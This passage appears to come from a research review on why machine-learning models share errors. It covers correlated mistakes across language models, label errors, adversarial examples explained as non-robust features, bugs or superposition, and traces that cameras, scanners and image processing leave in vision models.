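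These correlations are weaker evidence of a common error than they seem, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the outcomes are "yes" and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.8, since both forecasters are too low whenever the outcome is "yes" and too high whenever it is "no". Spiro compares the models' correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reports for human forecasters, but those people answered different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common error.

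*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) deals with this difficulty better. The study used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that you can't look up. Each of 15 open models answered every problem about 350 times. Averaging a model's answers to a problem removes most of their randomness. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and found that two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83.

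Some of this overlap arises in the same way as in the forecasting study. All 15 models pull their estimates toward roughly a million, so they overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. A few questions with very large or very small answers also inflated the correlation. Correlation measures that limit the influence of such questions gave 0.64 to 0.67, and removing the pull toward a million as well left 0.60 to 0.69, so most of the overlap has some other cause.

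Fortuna and Bertalanič also audited the answer key. They looked for questions where the middle half of the models' estimates lay within a factor of ten of one another but the models missed the official answer by a factor of about 30 or more. They found 29 such questions, or 5.5%. Four had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' common error by only about 5%, so wrong answers of this kind were not the main cause. The audit can't detect wrong answers in the key when the models disagree with one another.

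The answer key is a bigger problem in a study of writing systems. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether people write it from right to left. The models were between 74.5% and 81.5% accurate, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items. If their errors were independent and all items were equally hard, you would expect five or six.

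In 75 of the 172 cases, the models' shared answer was that a script is used for religion, but the answer key had the opposite. Fukui's explanation is that all the models learned from web text full of outsiders' descriptions of unfamiliar scripts as sacred. But Fukui built the key partly with a language model's help, and accepts that another expert could reasonably count Mongolian and Manchu as religious because people used them to copy Buddhist texts. The list of notable errors also includes the models' answers that Arabic script and Japanese hiragana use diacritics. These answers seem to be right, since Arabic has vowel marks above and below its letters, and hiragana has marks that turn "ka" into "ga".

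### Other reasons for shared mistakes

Shared training data is one possible reason that different models make the same mistakes. The main alternatives are faults in the test, inputs that are hard for any model, similar architectures, training on another model's outputs, and similar feedback training.

Even a few wrong labels can make accurate models look closely related. Suppose two models choose the better of two answers and make independent errors on 5% of questions. If 3% of the labels are wrong, both models will usually be marked wrong on those questions, which gives their measured errors a correlation of 0.33. If the models instead err on 35% of questions, the correlation is only 0.01. Label errors could therefore explain some of the tendency for more accurate models to share more mistakes. Using a strong model as the answer key doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that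 such a model overrates weaker models because it marks their wrong answers correct when they match its own.

The test procedure can cause overlap as well, as with the preference for certain answer letters that Ali found.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tried to rule out question difficulty as the reason models make the same mistakes. They studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Three strong judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models had an average accuracy of 66% and an average error correlation of 0.20. Errors were about as correlated between strong judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

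Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for how hard each question was for the open models. The average correlation between strong judges' errors stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is weaker evidence against difficulty as the explanation than it seems, because the open models' failures are a poor guide to what strong models find hard. On the first dataset, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong judges' errors. Goel and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They compared 130 language models and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but the similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

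For images, testing people can help show whether models make the same mistakes because the images are hard. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The error consistency was 0.71 between two quite different networks, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, 0.33 between people, and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. If the networks had failed just because the pictures were hard to recognise, people should have failed on many of the same ones.

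A model trained on another model's outputs can copy its mistakes. A copied mistake is evidence about the data behind the original model, and the copy adds no independent support. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a company can train on a competitor's outputs. If a model older than the suspected source makes the same mistake, that is evidence against copying. A stronger test is to train the same model with and without the other model's outputs.

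In feedback training, developers reward a model for answers that people or other models rate highly. If companies reward similar things, their models could acquire similar faults even if they were trained on different text. Goel and colleagues found that capability and shared mistakes were more strongly linked in models trained to follow instructions, which fits this idea. Hossain and colleagues tested it more directly by training three small open models as judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, but accuracy also barely changed (61.3% to 62.0%), so the training may have been too light to show how feedback affects commercial models.

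### Changing one thing at a time

Most of these explanations predict different results when you train new models and change only one part of the recipe.

| What you change | What you keep | If the new model does not share the mistake | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Data, architecture and objective | The mistake depends on chance in training | The data, the learning method or the test could be responsible |
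| Architecture | Data and objective | The architecture contributes to the mistake | The data, the objective or the test could be responsible |
| Dataset | Architecture and objective | The original data contributes to the mistake | The learning method or the test could be responsible, or both datasets have the same flaw |

"The test" here includes hard inputs and wrong labels. Each model version needs training runs with several random seeds. Otherwise, an ordinary difference between two runs could look like an effect of the architecture or the data.

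Comparing models that differ only in their random seed can't show that the data caused their shared errors, because the models also share an architecture. It does show how much overlap to expect from very similar models, which are often fooled by the same adversarial examples. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, about two thirds as high. Only the final stage of training used different seeds, so the errors of two Qwen models trained from scratch with different seeds might overlap less.

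Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks with different architectures, all trained on ImageNet. Errors were somewhat more consistent within a family of networks, but consistency was also high across families. On a set of 160 line drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers. That figure probably overstates the true value because it is the highest of 120 pairs and is based on few images, but the general pattern does not depend on that pair. The pattern is evidence against the details of any one architecture being the main cause of the shared errors, and ImageNet remains a possible cause.

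*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports a test of whether networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts from ImageNet. As this explanation predicts, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where the pictures have the textures of paintings, shared fewer errors than two different architectures both trained on ImageNet. Architecture still mattered when it restricted what a network could learn. A vision transformer, which is very flexible, shared more errors with ResNet-50 than with BagNet-9, which recognises objects from tiny patches of the image. Differences in accuracy could account for part of both results, because they limit how high kappa can be.

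Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, reduced that problem by comparing models with similar accuracy, between 74% and 78% on ImageNet. They paired each model with a reference ResNet-50 and counted the images that only one of the two got right. This number was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting point. It rose with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the objective, and was highest for models trained on other large datasets. Many of the models in that last group, such as CLIP, also had a different objective, so the dataset may not explain the whole increase.

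CLIP did better on images of man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on images of nature. A network trained on the same data as ResNet-50 but with a different architecture had no such specialty. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP differs because its training images were collected separately and in a very different way.

None of the four studies of shared mistakes in language models made these comparisons. Kim and colleagues adjusted for developer, architecture, size and accuracy, but they compared existing models, which also differ in their data and feedback training. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were hardly more correlated than other models (0.833 against 0.825). A quirk of one family's design is therefore an unlikely cause, but the cause could still be common training text or hard questions, and they leave it open. Spiro lists overlapping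 data, similar feedback training and similar architectures as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects.

Spiro offers one indirect argument that the errors come from the training data. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 across topics, so the models may have learned human biases from text. But this correlation rests on only five topics, and for questions resolved after the release it was −0.28.

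Fukui draws the strongest conclusion but compares the least varied models. Fukui argues that models from four companies, with different designs and training methods, would not make the same errors unless the errors came from the training text. But the companies' methods are not that different. All four are large language models that went through some form of feedback training, and some may have learned from others' outputs. A direct test would be to train two models of the same design, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without outsiders' descriptions of these scripts, and ask both which scripts are religious.

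## Separating the data's share from the learning method's share

Some mistakes depend on both the data and the learning method, as when the simple network learned the positions of the stars and moons instead of their shapes. This makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

The best-studied case of this problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known example in which an invisible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

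People make these alterations on purpose, so the errors they cause differ from the mistakes a model makes in ordinary use. But researchers can produce thousands of alterations and retrain small networks with little compute, so they can test explanations that would be hard to test elsewhere. Many researchers at first blamed overfitting, in which a network memorises accidents of its training examples, but overfitting didn't explain why an alteration made for one network often fools others with different architectures and training sets.

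### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one (say, dogs) and −1 for the other (cats). Two quantities then describe the feature:

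usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive, and robust if the second is also positive. Suppose two features have a usefulness of 0.5, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The first feature is robust because its usefulness is still 0.3, but the second drops to −0.3, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Ear shape might be a feature of the first kind, and a faint pattern across the pixels one of the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds because it only rewards usefulness on unaltered images.

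Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that useful but non-robust features exist. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. An image that people would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

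To a person, this training set looks mislabelled throughout. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing, if the alterations carried no information about the new classes. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled cats. The network trained on this version scored 43.7% on real photographs, whereas one that relied on visible shapes would have got nearly all of them wrong.

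The version with fixed wrong labels matters because robust features partly explain the result with random labels. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations in the random-label version can carry faint traces of robust features, which explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. With fixed wrong labels, the robust features point to the wrong class, so they can't account for the result.

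The same thing happens with medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version of the experiment on five datasets. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, the network trained on "mislabelled" images scored 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this could be leakage, since they didn't run the version with fixed labels.

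Mouton and colleagues also found that non-robust features can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking the model. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from altered images and so rely mostly on robust features. On microscope images of tissue, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. After changes such as blur, noise and compression, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. Adversarial training helped in this way on every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays.

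*Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features mislead networks even on unmodified photographs, using photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. Such a collection needs a comparison with chance, because any two networks will disagree about some images.

### How much of this belongs to the dataset

The mislabelling experiment shows that the patterns are in the images, but not that every learning method would pick them up. Ilyas and colleagues therefore rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that resisted small alterations much better than usual. They took this as evidence that the weakness is partly a property of the dataset, not inherent in standard training.

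Later work has weakened this part of the case. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with alterations of different sizes, measured in brightness levels out of 255. With changes of up to three levels per pixel, a network trained on the rebuilt images still had an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. With changes of up to eight levels, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the rebuilding was supposed to have removed. They conclude that the features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

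Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reached a similar view by changing the training objective. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each. Some networks learned from labels. Others learned without them, for instance by removing noise from images, and a simple classifier then used what they had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, when networks learned from labels, the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the accuracy that normal images gave. When networks learned by removing noise, the figure was only 14.1%. For the robust images, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

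Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective and aren't "real" features. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. They extracted the non-robust features from networks trained on labels, so it isn't surprising that these features suited supervised learning best. But the result shows that the same pattern in the data can matter a great deal under one learning method and very little under another.

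### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starting points. These alterations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but fooled a new network trained the same way only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

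Nakkiran then repeated the experiment, this time always giving each class the same wrong label. A network trained on his non-transferring examples scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. The first network gave the systematically wrong label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible content of the pictures together with the wrong names, as a person would have.

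He also built a task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can separate the two classes even after very large changes to every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, including those with wrong labels, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change about a ninetieth as large. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

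Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that such bugs exist. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They argue that fixing the bugs won't be enough while networks also rely on useful non-robust features. They add that Nakkiran's result supports the link between features and transfer, because new networks trained on the examples that didn't fool other networks learned nothing about the true classes.

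The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Even Nakkiran's bug depended partly on the data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on the black and white images become fragile only if some labels are wrong and the networks train long enough to memorise them.

### More features than dimensions

Neither side explained what goes on inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the cause may be how networks store features. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and you can think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store 100 features in it by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

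The drawback is interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, since few features are active at once, but an attacker can make many small effects add up. If 50 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, which may be enough to change the answer. The alteration looks like noise to people because the 50 features needn't have anything to do with cats.

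Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of this training, using an indirect measure of superposition. They had no way to vary superposition in a real network, so they couldn't determine how much of ResNet18's vulnerability it explains.

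In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the data's contribution from the network's. They trained small networks from different random starting points on three kinds of artificial data. When the inputs were independent, an attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time. This rose to 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Stronger correlations left the networks with fewer ways to arrange their features, so they ended up with nearly the same arrangement and the same weak points.

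When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. So in this setting, having fewer dimensions than classes made the weakness possible, and correlations in the data determined whether different networks shared it.

The evidence from more realistic networks is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they limited the last layer to two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples. Other explanations remain possible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, attributes them to the high dimensionality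 of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs that a network assigns to one class.

Superposition and non-robust features may be related. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that small alterations could easily swamp. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to fit into the same space. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the division is unlikely to be as clean in real images.

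### Asking sibling models

If some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data and others exploit accidents of one training run, it would help to be able to tell them apart. Crawford and colleagues do this by checking whether sibling models react to the same alteration. They train four siblings of the attacked network, with the same data, architecture and procedure but different random seeds, and average the probabilities that the siblings assign to each class. Then they calculate

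score = D(original image, altered image) / average D(ordinary image of the original class, ordinary image of the target class)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose someone has altered an image of a dog so that the attacked network classifies it as a cat. A score near 1 means the alteration changed the siblings' outputs about as much as replacing the image with one of a real cat would have. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network. Without the division, the score would depend on how confident the siblings usually are, because confident networks give larger distances between any two classes.

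Crawford and colleagues checked that the score measures something real by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered images. The networks had seen such changes in training, so they should still recognise a real feature afterwards. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Nakkiran's method builds examples that are meant not to transfer, and about 86% of these went back to the true label.

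The proportion of bugs depends on how large an alteration you allow. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that still work when the network's parameters shift slightly.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training |
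|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With changes of one level per pixel, most successful attacks on the standard network are therefore bugs, but that share falls as the changes get larger and is close to zero at eight levels. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs, but changing the features that siblings share still took just as large an alteration as before. The separation is fairly clean, since the data stayed the same and changing the learning method affected only one kind of weakness.

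Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, so any cut-off on the score is somewhat arbitrary. More importantly for diagnosis, a high score could be due to the siblings' shared architecture or objective instead of their data. Results from other architectures are a better guide. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the "mislabelled" images, and those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

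### When the data leave the answer open

The sibling test assumes that networks trained in the same way turn out similar, and Crawford and colleagues warn that the test may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test set but behave differently elsewhere.

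Suppose every collapsed lung in a set of X-rays has a drain next to it. One model might learn to detect the drain and another the collapsed lung. Both would score about the same on a test set from the same hospital, but their predictions would differ for patients who hadn't yet been treated. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of difference between models trained identically except for the random seed. Image classifiers that scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs varied more in their scores on corrupted ones, and models that detected eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

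Such a mistake depends on both the data and the seed. The training data had too few examples in which the two cues disagreed, so siblings trained on the same data with different seeds may differ in whether they make the mistake. More of those examples would have ruled it out. Finding this kind of gap requires comparing siblings on inputs unlike the training data, because the siblings look the same on the usual test set.

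The learning method can also influence which cue a model uses when several would work. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The figure rose to about 81% when the same architecture was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer helps to identify the object.

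So the architecture can learn shapes, and the data determined whether it did. But ImageNet contains shapes as well as textures, and people who look at its pictures don't come to rely on texture, so something in the training made the networks favour it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), traced part of this bias to the common practice of training on random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Milder cropping, together with blur, noise and colour changes, made networks favour shape.

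Later models are less biased toward texture. Google's ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer from 2023, chose the shape about 87% of the time. Models that combine vision and language also tend to favour shape more than the early networks did, though the wording of the question can shift the balance. A preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks, and it can't be assumed when explaining a current model's errors. It is hard to attribute the change to one cause because the newer models differ from ResNet-50 in data, size and objective all at once.

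### Artefacts as a third possibility

Buckner thinks the debate over features and bugs divides patterns too simply into signal and noise. Some patterns may be artefacts, which arise when a processing method interacts with what it processes. An artefact can predict something without being a property of the object you want to study. Once you know how it arises, you can remove it or use it as evidence.

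His first example is lens flare. You can roughly infer from the streaks in a photograph where a light source is and how bright it is, but their form depends on the lens as much as on the light. Photographers don't mistake the streaks for objects because they know what causes them. The lens's influence fits the finding by Li and colleagues that non-robust features matter much more under some objectives than others. It also suggests a test, since photographing the scene through a different lens should change the flare but not the objects in the scene.

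Buckner recommends running different learning methods on the same data and putting more trust in features that keep appearing. This test can miss artefacts that many methods share. Just as most lenses produce some kind of flare, several image networks could pick up the same pattern because of something they all do. He recognises part of the difficulty, which is that you need some idea of an artefact's cause before you know what to vary.

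In Buckner's second example, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a cycling route in Germany reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not part of the forest. Buckner suggests that you can tell the difference by intervening, because medicine that stopped the aura would leave the trees unchanged.

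That test is too strict for images. A white patch on an X-ray is good evidence of pneumonia, even though the patient would still have pneumonia if you edited the patch out. Buckner acknowledges that requiring causal control may be too strong in some sciences. The aura is also a malfunction in one person's brain, and another cyclist would probably not have seen it. This makes it a better analogy for Nakkiran's bugs, which sibling models don't share, than for the shared features of Ilyas and colleagues.

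The Gibbs phenomenon is the best of his analogies. You can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot marks the jump's location accurately but makes the jump look taller than it is. Mathematicians can derive the overshoot from the signal and the method together, so they know which of its properties to trust.

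Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniform to us. His claim that there is usually no truth about what an adversarial image depicts is less convincing. It may hold for computer-generated patterns, but a slightly altered photograph of a dog still depicts a dog.

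For adversarial examples, the work on superposition is the closest thing so far to the theory that Buckner asks for. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack on their toy networks from the arrangement of features, and the attacks they found closely matched it. In their image networks, the overlaps between classes were similar across random seeds and tended to follow visual resemblance, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. To that extent, a network's weak points are evidence of which classes look alike in its training data. The predictions were much poorer for networks with more room in their last layer, so weak points in those networks do not yet support that inference.

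## Testing the input pipeline and the sensor

Some of the patterns a model learns come from the equipment that recorded and processed its inputs. An early example involved chromatic aberration, which occurs because camera lenses bend different colours of light by slightly different amounts. In some photographs, this makes the green part of the picture a little smaller than the red and blue parts.

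Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They hoped this would force the network to learn what objects look like. They left a gap between the patches and randomly shifted each one by up to seven pixels so that the network couldn't just match lines and textures at the edges. For some photographs, the network found another shortcut. The separation between green and the other colours depends on where a patch sits relative to the lens, so the network could use it to locate each patch and work out their relative position.

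To demonstrate this, Doersch and colleagues trained a second network to locate single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel, a change people hardly notice, and the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. This increase is more informative than the comparison with guessing, because selecting the best 10% of images lowers any network's error. More than half of the network's advantage over guessing came from that colour difference, though some of this may have been due to real colours, such as green grass at the bottom of a picture. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that aberration is also an unreliable cue because it varies between lenses.

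If you suspect that a trace like this causes a repeated mistake, you can try to predict the device from the model's internal representation, process the same input in different ways, record the same scene with two devices, and check whether the mistake depends on the device or the scene. Predicting the device usually takes the least effort because existing images are enough, but it also provides the weakest evidence.

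### Predicting the device from the representation

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Some had learned from labelled pictures and some from unlabelled ones. Others, contrastive vision-language encoders such as CLIP, had learned to match pictures with captions.

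Ramos and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict from an encoder's output how a picture had been processed. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate for JPEG compression (six settings), sharpening (three) and resizing (three). Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Many of the differences are hard to see, and even the lowest JPEG quality was 75 out of 100. Interpolation, the formula that fills in pixels when software resizes a picture, was the hardest property to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

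Predicting the camera is harder to interpret, because people photograph different things with different cameras. A classifier might recognise a bird and predict a camera popular with birdwatchers. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and therefore split them so that no photographer's pictures were in both the training and the test set. They also masked the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. With nine manufacturers, random guessing would be 11% accurate. Every vision-language encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. Some of the encoders trained on labels stayed below 20%, and none of those trained without labels passed 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the content of the pictures probably gave clues about the camera.

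None of this shows that a trace caused an error. An encoder can carry information that doesn't affect the final answer, and interpolation seems to be an example. It was detectable in the best encoders, but when Ramos and colleagues changed it, the encoders' classifications mostly stayed the same. Failing to detect a trace isn't conclusive either, because a linear classifier can miss information that an encoder stores in a more complicated form.

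### Processing the same input in different ways

To find out whether the traces matter, Ramos and colleagues used each encoder to classify pictures by their neighbours. For a test picture from ImageNet, they found the ten training pictures with the most similar representations and took the most common class. They then varied which pictures had the same processing as the test picture:

| Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes | Effect on accuracy |
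|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test picture | Same | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
| Random | Random | Usually slightly lower |
| Same | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower for sensitive encoders |

The trace therefore helps when it correlates with the right answer and hurts when it correlates with a wrong one. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders trained without labels were the least.

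A common robustness test changes all the test pictures but not the training pictures, as in the second row. Here that test would have found very little. The last two rows are extreme cases, since Ramos and colleagues had to build a separate training set for every test picture. But real data can come close to them if, for example, a hospital's wards and emergency department store their X-rays differently.

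Ramos and colleagues suspected that vision-language encoders were more sensitive because developers train them without strong augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model with and without random changes to colour and blur. Training with these changes greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on classification. It also weakened traces of the camera, but less consistently. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, carries fewer traces of compression than others even though its developers didn't use heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues say they can't identify the cause definitively, partly because many of the training sets are private.

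CT scanning allows an unusually clean version of this test because software can reconstruct different images from the same raw X-ray measurements, using filters that make the image softer or sharper. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared soft and sharp images made from the same raw scans. A detector measured 155 lung nodules in both versions. The measured diameter changed by only 0.27 mm on average, but eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm thresholds that doctors use to decide on follow-up. Only the reconstruction can explain the difference, since the raw data were the same.

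In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category, and none of those above 10 mm did. Soliman counted a change only if it exceeded 0.41 mm, the variation expected between two scans of the same person. The errors went in both directions, so neither filter simply makes nodules look bigger.

The kind of mistake can also be a clue to its cause. Changing the filter affected the measured size but had no detectable effect on the detector's confidence that a nodule was present. Simulated noise, like that from a lower radiation dose, affected the confidence but had no detectable effect on the measured size. But Soliman tested only one detector, and the noise rarely made it miss a nodule. The simulations were also a poor guide to the size of the effects. A simulated change of filter shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as a real change did.

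Calculating error rates for each recorded scanner setting can miss such problems. In Soliman's data, the filter was labelled "STANDARD" for reconstructions that differed a great deal. Four simple measurements of the pixels, including noise and sharpness, distinguished them almost perfectly. Settings also vary between hospitals. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025) notes that many British centres adjust the processing to their own requirements. Radiologists can adapt to this, but it is less clear that AI products can.

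### Recording the same scene with two devices

Software changes can't reproduce everything about a different camera. Ramos and colleagues therefore took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. Nearly all the phones came out in 2018 or later, and the cameras in 2014 or earlier.

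The task was to find a given photograph's partner in a collection. In the first version, every photograph in the collection came from the other type of camera, so the camera couldn't help or mislead the encoder. In the second, only the partner came from the other type, and all the wrong photographs came from the same type as the given photograph. Every encoder did worse in the second version, and one fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

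The scenes and the partners were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the cameras. The sensor may not be the cause, though, because phones and older cameras also differ in their lenses and built-in processing. To isolate the sensor, you would have to save the raw data from both devices and process them identically, the reverse of what Soliman did.

Pathologists can run a similar test by putting the same glass slide through several scanners. Pairing scans of the same piece of tissue matters because tissue otherwise varies enough from place to place to hide the scanner's effect. When *SCORPION* (2025) plotted image patches from several scanners together, the patches overlapped so much that the scanners looked alike. Clear differences appeared when it compared each patch with the same piece of tissue on a reference scanner.

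Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that the choice of scanner biases even large models trained on many kinds of tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study in which models ranked cases from the same slides about equally well on every scanner, but the accuracy of their probabilities changed with the scanner. A hospital that acts on every probability above 50% could therefore treat the same patient differently after buying a new scanner, even though the usual measure of the model's performance had hardly changed.

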